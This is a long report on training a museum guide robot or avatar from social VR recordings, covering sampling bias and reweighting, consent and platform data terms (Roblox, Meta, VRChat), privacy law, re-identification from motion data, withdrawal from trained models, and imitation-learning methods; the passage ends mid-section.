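Some newcomers get no reply when they first speak up. A guide trained on such scenes might learn that it is normal to ignore a stranger's question. The silence might also have a technical cause. One interviewee described a setting that lets users hear only the people in their immediate circle, so the person who didn't reply may never have heard the question.

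Chen and colleagues were studying how newcomers settle into VRChat, so they left out people who had tried it once or twice and quit. Logs have a similar gap, since people who found VRChat unbearable leave little data. One interviewee thought that keeping two out of ten newcomers would be high. Whatever the true figure, people who dislike a platform's customs are more likely to leave than to stay and be recorded objecting to them.

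### Local customs, and whether they belong in a museum

On VRChat, even strangers commonly pat each other's heads and hug, but not everyone is comfortable with this. One person who spoke to Chen and colleagues was still not used to it, and another had often seen newcomers intimidated by it.

A robot museum guide shouldn't copy the head pats in VRChat recordings, because its hand would make physical contact. Even between avatars, touch can have a bad effect. *Virtually simulated interpersonal touch negatively affects perceived closeness and social affiliation* found that it made participants feel less close to their partner in experiments that included salsa lessons on a virtual island. The purpose of the pat might still be useful to the robot. If someone labelled the clips of head pats as greetings, the guide could learn from them when people greet each other, and wave instead.

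VRChat users like to gather in front of large virtual mirrors, where they can see their own avatars while they talk. They stand side by side and look at each other's reflections. Two visitors at a painting stand in much the same way, so a guide could learn from these clips that people may be deep in conversation without facing each other.

However, people at a mirror can see a newcomer coming up behind them, while visitors at a painting usually can't. A guide that learned how to approach people from recordings made at the mirror might walk up behind the visitors and start talking over their shoulders. It should use these recordings to learn the visitors' formation, and another source to learn its own path.

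Some VRChat users stay mute for months or years, by choice or from shyness, and take part by nodding, waving and standing with the group. The guide should learn to accept a nod as an answer, but not to hover silently next to people. VRChat users may take hovering for shyness, but museum visitors would probably find it sinister in a robot.

The behaviour of dance groups on VRChat is of little use to a guide, although they often include people with full-body tracking, which provides good movement data. The distances between dancers depend on the choreography, and nobody waits for a pause before joining in. A guide could still learn from passers-by, if they walk around the dancers rather than through them, since it will meet school groups sitting on the floor to draw.

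Avatar customs can change how far apart people stand, often without their noticing. VIVERSE reports that feminine avatars are common among both men and women. *When Friends become Strangers* found that friends prefer to stand further apart when an avatar's gender doesn't match its user's, that strangers are unaffected, and that users are largely unaware of the change. Two friends on VRChat may therefore stand further apart than they would in a museum. The guide will mostly approach strangers, so this matters more for judging whether two visitors are together than for deciding where to stop.

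Even in a small world made for students, users can develop their own habits. A student in UNIworld told Hasler that people turned their avatars on the spot when they were bored or waiting for a reply. They also moved to show teammates where to stand for a better view of a 3D object. The guide should learn to show people where to stand, as human guides do all the time, but a robot that spins while it waits would alarm people. Another student's team tried pointing at an object once and found it too confusing. UNIworld offered only 14 ready-made postures and gestures, so the problem may have been the gesture rather than pointing in general.

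### Correcting the mixture with weights

If a group is over-represented, the simplest correction is to count its clips less. Suppose the museum has 10,000 clips of people approaching each other, and that 70% show minors, whose recordings also raise harder questions of consent. In the museum, only 15% of visitors are minors. Each clip gets a weight, which is its group's share of the museum's visitors divided by its share of the clips:

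- Minors: 0.15 / 0.70 ≈ 0.21
- Adults: 0.85 / 0.30 ≈ 2.83

During training, an error on an adult's clip then counts about 13 times as much as an error on a minor's.

For example, if minors stopped 0.8 metres from each other on average and adults 1.2 metres, the plain average over the clips would be 0.92 metres and the weighted average would be 1.14 metres. The weighted average is right for the museum's mix of visitors, although an average across groups may not suit any one group.

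The price is precision. Most of the result now depends on 3,000 clips, and the other 7,000 contribute little. A standard formula for the effective sample size, where *w* is the weight of each clip, is

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

The weights add up to 10,000 and their squares to about 24,400, so the effective sample is 10,000² / 24,400, or about 4,100 clips. The weighted average is roughly as precise as an average over 4,100 clips that already had the right mixture. Discarding minors' clips until they made up 15% would leave only 3,529, so weighting wastes less data.

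The formula assumes that the clips are independent and that both groups vary equally. Platform data can easily violate the first assumption. If one adult supplied 1,000 of the 3,000 adult clips, that person's clips would carry 28% of the total weight. The museum should count people as well as clips, and limit how much any one person contributes.

The program also has to identify which users are minors. An avatar's appearance is unreliable evidence of age on a platform where role-play is common. Chen and colleagues describe newcomers who assumed that users resembled their avatars and later felt deceived. A program that guessed age or gender from avatars would make the same mistake.

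Weighting becomes unreliable when a group is nearly absent from the recordings. If people over 65 are 20% of the museum's visitors but appear in only 20 of the 10,000 clips, each of those clips gets a weight of 100, and the effective sample falls to about 480. If one of the 20 people was drunk, a twentieth of the guide's data on older visitors would come from that person. If there are no such clips, the formula divides by zero. Hasler had only 11 students from Arab countries, too few for the statistical test that compared Asian and European students, and larger weights would not have added any students.

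An absent setting is just as hard to replace, because reweighting nightclub clips will not produce examples of people lowering their voices in front of a painting. Weighting by age also assumes that adults on the platform behave like adults in the museum. An adult who plays children's games online might be a parent supervising a child or someone who likes the games, and neither is obviously a good stand-in for a retired visitor.

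Correcting for more differences at once leaves fewer clips in each group. Four age groups, five languages, three kinds of equipment and three levels of experience make 180 combinations, with an average of 56 clips each, and many would have none. Recording people from the missing groups would help more than a better formula. The staged study could add twenty sessions with older participants who had never worn a headset.

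### One norm for each community, or one for all

Even a well-balanced set of recordings leaves open whether the guide should learn a separate norm for each community or a single norm for everybody.

There are good reasons to learn separate norms. Japanese and Italian participants preferred different distances, and the great majority of the norms that people listed for Malle and colleagues applied to only one scene. A single norm would tend to reflect whichever group supplied the most clips. But VRChat reports more than 250,000 active communities, so learning a norm for each is not feasible, and even with a few dozen norms, most would have little data.

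Somebody also has to decide which community a visitor belongs to. In a virtual world, the room they are in may indicate this. In a museum, the guide would have to guess from faces, clothes and accents, which is stereotyping even when the averages behind the guess are correct. The guide would stand at the wrong distance from a visitor who grew up in Milan with Japanese parents, and the visitor might well realise that it had judged them by their appearance.

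A single norm avoids this insult and can use all of the data, but people in different places may not be equally happy with the result. *A comparative psychological evaluation of a robotic avatar in Dubai and Japan* showed people videos of a remotely operated android doing a receptionist's work. Participants from Japan were particularly likely to feel more discomfort watching the android than watching a human. A guide that people like in one country may therefore need a different manner in another, as much because of how people feel about robots as because of the distance they prefer.

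The better compromise seems to be basing the norm on the place and setting, which the museum knows, rather than on the guide's guess about who the visitor is. Engineers could train one guide on all the recordings, with the country, type of room and equipment as additional inputs. The guide would learn common norms, such as waiting for a pause, from all the clips, while the distance it keeps could vary from place to place. Hasler expects a virtual room that looks like a lecture hall to bring out lecture-hall behaviour. If this holds for galleries too, recordings from the virtual gallery would be more useful than we would expect from their number.

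Visitors in the same room will still differ, and the guide can only find out how by watching them. It would make sense for the guide to start at the far end of the range of distances that people in that museum find normal, then come closer if the two visitors turn and step towards it. Starting too close is harder to correct, because by the time they step back, the guide has already interrupted them.

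## Consent and the right to use the recordings

People made most of the recordings considered so far for purposes other than training a museum guide. Beat Saber players wanted to prove their scores, and Roblox users were just playing. Whether the museum may reuse the recordings depends on what these people agreed to, the platform's contract with developers, and privacy law. Either the contract or the law can rule out a use even if every participant would have allowed it.

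### Who agrees, and to what

| How permission works | Who agrees | To what | What withdrawal can achieve after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research consent | Each participant, beforehand | A named study, plus later uses if the form lists them | Deletion of the clips, and a retrained model if the researchers promised one |
| Paid collection | Each person recorded | Usually a broad licence | Whatever the contract allows, plus any legal right to erasure |
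| Volunteered recordings | Whoever hands over the file, but not the other people in it | Whatever the request described | Deletion of the collector's copy, but not of copies that others have downloaded |
| Platform terms | Anyone who opens an account, or a child's parent | Running and improving the service, sometimes including AI training | Often little under the contract, more under European law |
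| Opt-out | Nobody actively, since silence counts as agreement | Uses that the platform chooses | Removal from future training, and from existing models if the platform updates them |

Research consent suits the staged study best, because the museum can describe exactly what it wants to do. The form should mention the robot as well as the avatar, and say who else will get the recordings, since someone glad to help a museum may not want to help a company that makes security robots.

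Informed consent is harder to get when a study includes an actor who behaves badly, because participants who read on the consent form that a stranger will stand too close will be ready for it. The researchers could say beforehand that they are holding back some details, explain everything after the session, and then ask again for permission to use the recording.

Paying people makes the exchange more explicit, but the buyer usually wants to be able to reuse the data for purposes it hasn't thought of yet. If the museum pays participants, it should let them keep the money when they withdraw. Otherwise, those who need the money most will be less free to change their minds than the others.

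When people volunteer a recording, their consent covers only what they were asked to agree to. The Beat Saber players in BOXRR-23 shared their replays with other players, so it's hard to argue that they volunteered to train robots. Someone who attaches a recording to an abuse report has likewise agreed only to let moderators look at it.

A museum could instead ask users to request their own data from a platform and donate it. VRChat's *U.S. State Data Privacy Laws Disclosure* (2024) includes a right to receive a copy of one's personal information, and the information VRChat collects includes voice, head movement and eye movement. It isn't clear that the copy would contain any movement, because VRChat has to process head movement to animate an avatar but may not keep a record of it. Even a complete copy would cover only one side of a conversation.

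Platform terms are the form of consent that covers the most people and gets the least thought from them. VRChat Wiki's *Legal & Guidelines* notes that VRChat's documents bind even users who don't read them. Under Roblox's *Terms of Use* (2026), users grant the company a perpetual, irrevocable licence to the content they create or transmit and to "any related interaction data". Roblox may use both to run and improve its services, which includes training machine-learning models. The clause gives no examples of interaction data, but the term could plausibly cover who walked up to whom and what they did next, which is what a guide would learn from.

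Roblox requires a parent to read and accept these terms before a child plays, and the terms bind any parent who lets the child play. A parent could therefore license a nine-year-old's behaviour for AI training without knowing the clause exists.

Roblox also offers an opt-out, but only to creators. According to Roblox's *AI data sharing* (2026), the sharing setting is on by default for games, avatar items and paid assets published since 10 July 2024, and off by default for older ones. Creators cannot switch it off for free assets in the Creator Store. According to Roblox's 2024 announcement *Review Your Generative AI Data Sharing Preferences*, only a group's owner can choose to share content the group owns.

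Roblox lists "user activity on our platform" among the sources for its public generative AI systems, and says that it filters out personal information. Players can ask Roblox to delete their personal information. Its sharing setting covers what creators publish, so someone who only visits a Roblox gallery cannot use it to withhold data about how they walked around.

VIVERSE takes the opposite default. It promises not to train AI models on users' data or content, and says that any future training would need their explicit opt-in. Most of its explanation concerns creators' uploads, such as videos that its software turns into 3D scenes. The promise covers VIVERSE and, for one tool, its supplier Tripo3D, so it would not stop a visitor from recording everyone else in the room.

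### What Roblox keeps from ordinary play

Roblox plans to train non-player characters on its users' activity. However, according to its *Privacy and Cookie Policy* (2026), it does not store the physical movement it collects from users who join with a VR headset, and uses that movement only to provide the experience.

If so, Roblox's archive lacks the real head and hand movements of its VR users. The promise doesn't clearly cover the avatar's position in the game, which is separate data. Roblox collects information about the state of a game to detect rule-breaking, and about how people interact with their devices for security and safety.

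None of those specific purposes is training characters to behave like people, but Roblox also lists much broader ones, such as improving its service and researching relevant technologies. Roblox presumably relies on these and on the licence in its terms of use to justify the character training, though it doesn't say so explicitly in either document.

Roblox may use recordings from its audio features, which are open to users aged 13 and over, for training and product improvement where the law allows. In the European Economic Area, it asks for consent first and excludes voice chat on private servers. Two users in the same conversation could therefore have different protections, even though one user's recording is hard to interpret without the other's.

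If the museum built its gallery on Roblox, it would get little of this data automatically. Creators receive usernames, game metrics and each player's region, among other things. Roblox's terms give a game's creator a licence to train models on content that users publish inside the game, such as drawings they leave on a gallery wall. But they forbid users to access Roblox's services to train AI on "Virtual Content", which includes games and avatar items. Neither clause clearly covers visitors' paths through the gallery, so the museum should ask Roblox before logging them.

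### What a museum may record through a headset

The staged study seems to avoid these problems because every participant would sign a consent form, but the headset's maker may have its own rules. Meta's *Developer Data Use Policy* (2026, last updated 2 July) restricts what developers on its Horizon platform can do with "User Data", even when users have agreed to broader use.

Developers may use this data to run their app and to improve it for the user who supplied the data. They may also analyse it to improve the app, if the results don't identify anyone, and use it to comply with the law. Section 4.1 prohibits other uses unless Meta has allowed them in another agreement. Using the data to improve the avatar guide inside the same app might be a permitted use, at least for visitors who come back. Training a robot that works in a building is much harder to describe as improving the app.

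Other clauses conflict with the design of the study more directly:

- Section 4.3 bans selling, licensing or lending the data, so the museum couldn't publish it for other researchers in the usual way.
- Section 4.6 bans using it to work out who someone is, including with technology that recognises people by their gait.
- Section 4.7 bans combining it with other data, including data that the developer collected separately. The study would combine headset movement with sensors on the waist and feet, separate microphones and participants' answers afterwards.

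These limits apply to User Data, which includes "Device User Data" but not "Developer User Data", and the definitions of those two categories overlap. Device User Data is any data about a person that a developer obtains directly from a Quest headset. Meta specifically includes the headset's position, sensor data from the microphone, and calculated data about hands, body, face and eyes. Developer User Data is personal data that a developer independently collects through an app, including "inputs from the end user through the Meta Quest device".

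If a visitor raises a hand to open a menu, the position of the hand fits both definitions, because it comes directly from the headset and is also an input. Meta's glossary has no rule for which definition takes precedence. It seems safer to treat tracking data as Device User Data, and to reserve the other category for things like typed answers and menu choices. The museum might prefer to treat all movement as input, but any developer could then do the same, and the limits on hand and body data would restrict almost nothing.

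The participants' consent may not be enough to allow training on their recordings. Meta lets a developer share User Data with a third party if the user expressly agrees and the developer keeps proof. But consent isn't on the list of permitted purposes, and developers must not help others do what the policy prohibits. It's unclear whether a participant could have the app send her recording to the museum's research team for training. The museum could ask Meta for written permission, use another maker's headsets after reading that maker's terms, or track participants with cameras around the room, as Embody 3D did.

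A VRChat world may not send data collected from users to anyone's servers except VRChat's, unless VRChat agrees separately in writing. This rule is in the *Material License Agreement* (2021), which VRChat Wiki still lists as the current licence for VRChat's development kit. A museum, for example, would need that agreement to build a VRChat gallery that uploads everyone's positions to the museum's own computers.

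VRChat's main terms of service date from 9 February 2026. A user copied an earlier version into Diffchecker's *VRChat Terms of Service update 2025/08/16 (JST)* (2025). That version barred creators from building features that collect users' real identities or addresses in a world, but allowed them to collect these elsewhere with consent. The museum should check whether the current terms keep this rule. VRChat's 2024 disclosure seems to give the company little basis for training on movement data. It lists the purposes for voice, head and eye movement as providing access, understanding how people use the platform and personalising it. It lists "improve the platform" for several other kinds of data but not for these.

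These are good reasons to hold the study in gallery software that the museum runs itself. The museum would still have to deal with the headset's maker, but not with a second company's rules about virtual worlds.

### Why removing names is not enough

If the museum deletes every name from its recordings and publishes the rest, the participants might still be poorly protected, as *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users from Head & Hand Motion Data* (2023) showed. Nair and colleagues trained a classifier on five minutes of recorded movement from each of 55,541 Beat Saber players, then tested whether it could recognise the same people in other recordings.

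Given 100 seconds of head and hand movement, the model identified the right player among 55,541 with 94.33% accuracy. With ten seconds, its accuracy was 73.20%. Some of the clues are physical, such as head height and reach, while others come from the way the player moves.

These figures may not carry over to a gallery. The researchers trained and tested the classifier on players who were all slicing blocks. Two people chatting in front of a painting move less and do more varied things, so they may be harder to identify. But a hundred sessions of three people would involve at most 300 participants, so an attacker would have far fewer people to tell apart.

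The attacker would also need a named recording. Some participants will have already supplied one, because leaderboards show players' replays next to their usernames. The attacker might then use the museum's files to connect a username to what that person said in the gallery and how they reacted to a pushy stranger.

Participants' movements can also reveal things they never mentioned. In *Inferring Private Personal Attributes of Virtual Reality Users from Head and Hand Motion Data* (2023), Nair and colleagues surveyed 1,006 people about their background, habits and health, and compared the answers with recordings of them playing Beat Saber. Simple models could infer more than 40 attributes from movement alone.

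Some companies promise to separate old data from users' accounts, but this may not make the data anonymous. Headset owners can choose to share additional data with Meta, including hand and body tracking. Meta says it will disassociate this data from their accounts once it no longer needs the data to provide the service or improve tracking. Removing the account name makes the data harder to misuse, but somebody with another recording of the same person might still be able to match the two.

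One response is to alter the movement data. MetaGuard, an early tool from Nair's group, adds random noise to measurements such as height and arm span. *Deep Motion Masking* (2023) describes a later method from the group, which uses neural networks to change the features that identify a person while trying to preserve the person's actions. In a study with 182 participants, the group found this method more private and more usable than earlier systems.

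Some of the features the museum wants to learn from may also identify people. One visitor may always hesitate for half a second before speaking or turn her shoulders before her head. Masking software designed for a game might remove these habits, leaving the guide with less detail to learn from. The museum could test this by training one guide on the original recordings and another on masked ones, then comparing how well they predict when real people start to speak. Until someone has done so, keeping the recordings private is a better protection than masking them and publishing them online.

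### The law on movement, voices and children

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), recordings of identifiable people are personal data, and an organisation needs a legal basis to use them. One basis is consent, and another is legitimate interests, which requires the organisation to weigh its reasons against the interests of the people recorded, particularly if they are children. In Europe, Roblox relies on consent for training on voice recordings, and on a combination of contract and legitimate interests for data about how people interact with its games.

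The GDPR's definition of biometric data includes behavioural characteristics, so it can cover the way someone moves. But the stricter rules for biometric data apply only when an organisation processes it to identify a particular person. Matching a participant's movements to her Beat Saber account has that purpose, but training a guide to wait for a pause doesn't. The separate strict rules for health data could apply if the museum labelled recordings by a tremor or a limp.

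The museum would do best to ask participants for explicit consent, even where it could argue for another legal basis. It can easily ask them, and they could reasonably be surprised to learn that their recorded behaviour was used to train a robot. The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, partly to make AI training easier, so the museum should check the text in force when it starts recording.

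Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act is narrower, but the consequences of breaching it are harsher. It covers fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of the retina, iris, or hand or face geometry, but not gait. An organisation has to publish a retention schedule and obtain a written release before collecting any of the data the Act covers. People can sue for $1,000 if a breach was negligent and $5,000 if it was intentional or reckless. A 2024 amendment stopped these sums from multiplying each time an organisation scans the same person in the same way.

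Ordinary recordings of head movement and speech probably fall outside this law, but some processing could bring them within it. Software that separates speakers in a shared recording may build a profile of each voice, which a court might treat as a voiceprint. Giving each participant a separate microphone avoids the need for such software. A lawyer could also argue that detailed finger tracking involves a scan of hand geometry. A written release from every participant in Illinois would be a simple precaution.

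Children need more protection. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) amended its Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule in 2025, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. The rule applies to companies that aim online services at children under 13 or know they are collecting data from them. Its definition of personal information now includes any biometric identifier that can be used to recognise someone automatically, such as "gait patterns". The FTC had proposed to include all data derived from gait, but dropped that wording. Raw head and hand movement isn't quite a gait pattern, but the work of Nair and colleagues makes it hard to argue that it can't be used to recognise someone.

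A service needs separate parental consent to disclose a child's data to third parties unless the disclosure is integral to the service. When the FTC explained the amendments, it said that disclosure for AI training is not integral. A platform therefore couldn't give recordings of young children to the museum just because their parents had allowed them to play. A platform that trains its own models on the data doesn't need the separate consent for disclosure, but it still needs ordinary parental consent and may not keep the data indefinitely.

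Meta collects gameplay data from children's accounts, including actions in a game, and also collects audio and video when the microphone and cameras are on.

Recording only adults would avoid the problem but leave the museum's guide with no data on the children who visit. A better plan is to train the first version on adults and later invite families to separate sessions. Parents would sign for their children, but a child could still choose to stop.

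### Withdrawing from a trained model

Suppose a participant takes part in March and withdraws in September, after the museum has trained its guide. The museum can easily delete her recordings if it knows which ones are hers. Deleting them keeps them out of all later training, but the existing guide will still have learned from them.

Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier use of the data unlawful, but it's less clear what happens to a model already trained on that data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. Regulators have to consider how likely it is that someone could extract the data from the model. A small model that had memorised one participant's unusual walk might not count as anonymous, while one that had learned only an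 average waiting time probably would.

An organisation that had no right to use its training data can lose the model as well as the data. In 2022, the FTC required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy any algorithms derived from data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without proper parental consent. The museum could lose far more from a bad consent form than from one participant withdrawing.

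When someone withdraws consent, the cleanest remedy is to retrain the model without that person's recordings. For a very large model, this may be too expensive to repeat for each person, so researchers have looked for shortcuts. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposes dividing the data into separate parts, training a model on each, and combining their outputs. The organisation then has to retrain only the model that used the withdrawn recordings. But each model learns from less data, which is a serious drawback for a museum with only a thousand recorded approaches in total.

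The museum doesn't need the shortcut, because it could start from a general model of human movement, keep a copy, and then train on 100 person-hours of its own recordings. To remove someone's recordings, it would repeat only the last stage without them. It could promise to do this every three months and install the new version in every avatar and robot. That would be a stronger promise than Roblox makes to creators who stop sharing. Roblox removes their data from the training set within 30 days and updates the affected models within 365 days, but doesn't explain whether "updated" means retrained from the beginning.

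The museum has to know whose recordings are whose to keep its promise. If it destroys the list that links names to files, it can no longer find the participant's clips. It could ask her to put on a headset for 100 seconds and search for matching movement, but that would be the biometric identification that deleting the names was meant to prevent. It makes more sense to replace names with codes, lock the list away, and tell participants that they can withdraw until a set date, when the museum will destroy the list.

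Withdrawal also affects the other people in a session. If each participant has a 3% chance of withdrawing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one person in a group of three withdraws is 1 − 0.97³, or about 9%. The museum can expect to lose all or part of about nine of its hundred sessions, and could record ten extra to allow for this.

### When one person in the room says no

In the staged study, nobody starts until all three participants have agreed. Getting everyone's consent becomes harder once the virtual gallery opens and the museum wants to record ordinary visitors. If each person agrees with probability *p*, independently of the others, everyone in a room of *n* people agrees with probability *pⁿ*.

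| Share of visitors who agree | Room of 3 | Room of 5 | Room of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |

If visitors decide independently, an 80% consent rate means that everyone consents in only 33% of rooms of five (0.8⁵) and 11% of rooms of ten (0.8¹⁰). But friends tend to copy each other. If a room of ten held five couples, and each couple made one decision, the figure would be 33% instead of 11%. The museum should count how many rooms have everyone's consent in practice before relying on the formula.

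Dropping every session in which somebody refused is the simplest policy and the easiest to explain to visitors. A classroom study kept only the sessions in which everyone consented. However, this policy biases the data towards small groups. If the museum recorded 100 rooms of three and 100 rooms of ten, it could expect to keep 51 of the first and 11 of the second. Rooms of ten would fall from half of the recordings to less than a fifth, and the guide would learn little about crowds.

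Masking the person who refused saves more of the session. The museum could remove her voice and replace her with a plain cylinder marking roughly where she stood. The guide could then learn why others walked around that spot. But the museum would still be using her position after she had said no, and the others' replies might repeat what she had said. If it removed the cylinder too, people would appear to swerve around nothing. The museum should therefore offer masking to visitors as a choice, and show them what remains, rather than apply it to people who refuse.

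Using only one side of the interaction means keeping the movements and voices of people who consented and discarding everyone else's. This is enough for learning how an arm moves when it points, but not for learning when to speak, because imitation learning then needs the situation as well as the response. The guide's training data would include a visitor saying "sorry, go ahead" but not the interruption that led to it.

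Cutting the session into smaller scenes would often be better than dropping it entirely. An approach to two visitors involves three people, and the other seven in the room may be too far away to affect it. If two people out of ten refuse, 56 of the 120 possible groups of three consist entirely of people who agreed, so nearly half of the approaches could still be usable if all groups were equally likely. The museum would have to remove the two people's data before anyone viewed the recording, and discard any scene where they came close enough to be seen or heard.

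The best option would be to ask people before they enter. The gallery could have two copies of each room, and the museum would record only one. A sign at the entrance to the recorded copy would explain the reason for recording, and visitors would have to agree before going in. People who dislike recording would be missing from the data, and visitors who know they are being recorded may behave more politely than usual. But nobody would have to miss the exhibition to avoid being recorded, and the museum would seldom need to repair a session afterwards.

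### A checklist for the museum guide

1. Run the virtual gallery on the museum's own software, and get written permission from the headset's maker to combine its tracking data with other data and train a robot on it. If the maker refuses, use other equipment.
2. Check the licence of any outside collection, such as Embody 3D, for use in a guide that serves the public.
3. Ask for separate agreement to the avatar, the robot and any sharing with other researchers, so that someone can accept one and refuse another.
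4. Ask again after sessions with the actor, once participants know what happened.
5. Start with adults. Hold family sessions later, with consent from parents and a way for children to stop.
6. Give each participant a microphone, and do not build voice or movement profiles that could identify them.
7. Store codes instead of names, keep the list separately, and tell participants when the museum will destroy it.
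8. Note which sessions went into each version of the guide. When someone withdraws, delete their data, retrain at the next fixed date and replace the old version everywhere.
9. Offer ordinary visitors a recorded room and an unrecorded one with the same exhibits.
10. Keep the movement recordings off the public internet, even without names.

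## Training an agent on the recordings

Suppose the museum has finished its hundred sessions and has about a thousand recorded approaches. It now has to use them to train a policy, the function that maps what the guide perceives to what it does next. Each recorded approach is a demonstration, an example of human behaviour for the guide to learn from.

No published study seems to have trained an agent on logs of ordinary social VR users and then tested whether it followed their norms. Roblox's NPC project may come closest, but it aims to produce good players. Published precedents used purpose-built games, recruited participants or simulated people, but they still give a fair idea of which methods work and what each misses.

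### From a log to training examples

The headsets, microphones and body sensors run on separate clocks, which engineers have to align. If a visitor's microphone stamps everything 300 milliseconds late, a newcomer who waited for her to finish will appear to have interrupted her. Participants could clap at the start of each session, so that engineers can match the sound to the hand movement, and again at the end to reveal any drift. Networks also add a delay, so the log should record what each headset was displaying at each moment. Otherwise the guide may learn to respond to things that the newcomer hadn't seen yet.

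The engineers then cut the log into episodes. An episode could start when the newcomer turns towards the pair and end ten seconds after the first words, which leaves time for a reaction. The engineers should keep the approaches that people abandoned, because if every episode ends with the newcomer talking, the guide will learn that approaching people always leads to talking to them. The episodes from one session should all go into training or all go into testing, because the same three people appear in them.

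A log gives each person's place in the room, but visitors care about where the guide is relative to them. If a visitor stands at *p_v*, facing in direction *ψ*, and the guide is at *p_g*, then the guide's position from her point of view is

p′ = R(−ψ)(p_g − p_v)

where R(−ψ) is a rotation that makes "straight ahead of her" the same direction every time. A guide 1.2 metres in front of her then has the same coordinates in every room. The engineers would do this for both visitors, and add the distances to the exhibit and the nearest wall, which the conversion would otherwise remove.

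In *Immersive machine learning for social attitude detection in virtual reality narrative games*, Dobre, Gillies and Pan (2022) put 13 people in a virtual bedroom where a character talked about her family for about five minutes. Participants listened three times: first without instructions, then while trying to win her trust, then while exploring the room. An expert watched the recordings in VR and marked when each participant seemed engaged with the character, and the researchers trained a model to reproduce those marks.

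The model matched the expert's judgement 83% of the time when it used relative features, such as the participant's distance from the character, and 60% of the time when it used raw positions. The researchers had moved the character partway through the study. In the later sessions, the version using raw positions detected about 6% of the engaged moments, compared with 84% for the version using relative features. The training data for both versions included sessions with the character in each place.

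A model that always predicted "not engaged" would have scored about 58%, so the 83% is less impressive than it sounds. Dobre and colleagues also divided their data by session rather than by person, so the model may have been tested on people who were also in its training data. But neither problem explains the gap between the two versions.

Next, the engineers decide what the policy receives as input, called the observation, and what it can do. The observation should contain only what the finished guide will be able to perceive. The software running a virtual gallery has the exact position of everyone behind the guide, but a robot may not be able to sense them. The policy's actions, chosen 15 times a second, might be a walking speed, a turn, a direction to point in and whether to talk.

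At that rate, the right choice is usually to do nothing new. If a newcomer waits ten seconds for a pause, the episode has 150 steps of silence and one step of starting to talk. A policy that never talks would be right 99.3% of the time but useless as a guide to joining a conversation, so the engineers should give more weight to the rare steps where someone starts a new action.

Finally, retargeting converts the recorded movements to a body with other proportions or joints. Suppose a participant whose shoulder is 1.4 metres from the floor points at a detail in a painting. A robot with its shoulder at 1 metre that copied the angle of her arm would point 40 cm too low. The engineers should keep the target and recalculate the angle. If a robot on wheels can't sidestep, they would have to replace sidesteps with turns. They should retarget the recordings before training, so that the policy never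 learns movements the robot can't make.

### Learning what usually happens next

The simplest way to learn from episodes is to count what happens in them. Orkin and Roy (2007) did this in *The Restaurant Game*, using recordings of an online game that paired strangers as a waitress and a customer. Players clicked on objects and typed to each other, with vague goals such as having dinner. In four months, 3,355 people completed 5,200 games of about ten minutes each.

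From these games, Orkin and Roy built a Plan Network, which stores how often each action or word follows the ones before it. In their example, customers sit down and look at the menu in 3,000 games and eat next in 1,000 of those, so the probability of eating next is about 0.33. Combining these probabilities over a whole game gives an estimate of how typical the game was.

The researchers trained the network on 4,800 games, then had ten people rate 300 other games by how closely they resembled a real restaurant visit. The network's scores for those games had a correlation of 0.576 with the human ratings, so they accounted for about a third of the variation in the ratings. This is encouraging because the network had data only from a virtual restaurant, while the raters were thinking of real ones. The players seem to have followed many of the same manners in the game as they would in a real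 restaurant.

The network's failures are more relevant to norms. It considered only a few actions at a time, so it did not detect omissions such as leaving without ordering or paying. It also failed to flag a game in which the two players filled the restaurant with pie and beer, because serving pie and beer is normal. A guide with this fault might greet the same couple repeatedly, because each greeting is polite on its own.

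Orkin and Roy expected thousands of typical games to outweigh aberrant behaviour. That works for rare behaviour, such as a customer stealing the cash register, but it wouldn't remove rudeness that most players share. They got their best results from separate models of the waitress and the customer, but the guide's task depends on how people respond to each other. Orkin and Roy acknowledged that an agent would need to know when to expect the other player to take a turn.

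In *Capturing and Generating Social Behavior with The Restaurant Game*, Orkin and Roy (2010) presented an agent that could play either role. It imitated one recorded player at a time and switched to another recording when its partner did something unexpected. In *Automatic Learning and Generation of Social Behavior from Collective Human Gameplay*, they report that the agent preserved the local coherence of human interaction. But it chose its replies by similarity of wording, with no information about their meaning, and sometimes chose badly. Orkin later had crowd workers annotate the logs. Researchers also applied the approach to a physical robot, using a game called Mars Escape.

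Even with thousands of games, the project still needed people to label what was happening in them. The museum should budget for this labelling from the start.

Another way to supply meaning is to build it into the virtual world. *Virtual Institutions* (Bogdanovych, Simoff and Esteva) describes worlds with a layer of formal rules that specify the roles people can have, which rooms each role may enter, what can happen in each room and what obligations follow. When someone clicks a door handle, the software turns the click into a formal request, and the door opens only if the rules allow it.

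Every user has a software agent that watches while the user controls the avatar and can take over later. The agent builds a graph of the formal steps the user took, with a probability for each, and stores the movements in between. If the user then types a command for one of those steps, the agent follows the most probable route to it. The world supplies the information that the user was, for example, registering for an auction, so the agent doesn't have to work this out from coordinates.

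A virtual gallery could likewise mark two visitors as "in conversation" and treat speaking to them as a formal step. But the rules would give the agent only the norms that a designer had thought to write down. And if the software blocks every forbidden step, the log will contain no breaches or reactions to them. Bogdanovych and colleagues left to future work the experiments on whether their agents behave believably.

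### Predicting the next action

Behavioural cloning replaces the counts with a neural network. Training adjusts the network's parameters *θ* to minimise

L(θ) = −E[ Σₜ log π_θ(aₜ | o≤ₜ) ]

Here *aₜ* is what the person did at step *t*, *o≤ₜ* is everything they had observed by then, and *π_θ* is the probability the policy gives to that action. E is an average over the demonstrations. Training raises the probability the policy gives to what the person did.

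Cloning the recorded behaviour can recover a regularity in great detail, including how it varies with the situation, but not whether anyone would mind a different choice. If newcomers in the recordings interrupt in 10% of the cases that look alike to the guide, a perfectly cloned guide will also interrupt in 10% of them.

DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group used behavioural cloning on a much larger scale in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020). Pairs of people controlled simulated robots in a virtual playroom full of toys and furniture. One player received a prompt, such as to ask the other player to bring an object, and made up an instruction that suited the room. The other player had to carry it out. The group collected 610,608 episodes, averaging 55 seconds each. The agents received low-resolution images and text, and controlled the robots much as the human players did.

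#### Averaging two groups

Cloning can go wrong when a policy has to produce a single number, such as how far away to stop. Engineers often train such a policy to minimise squared error, the square of the difference between its number and the person's.

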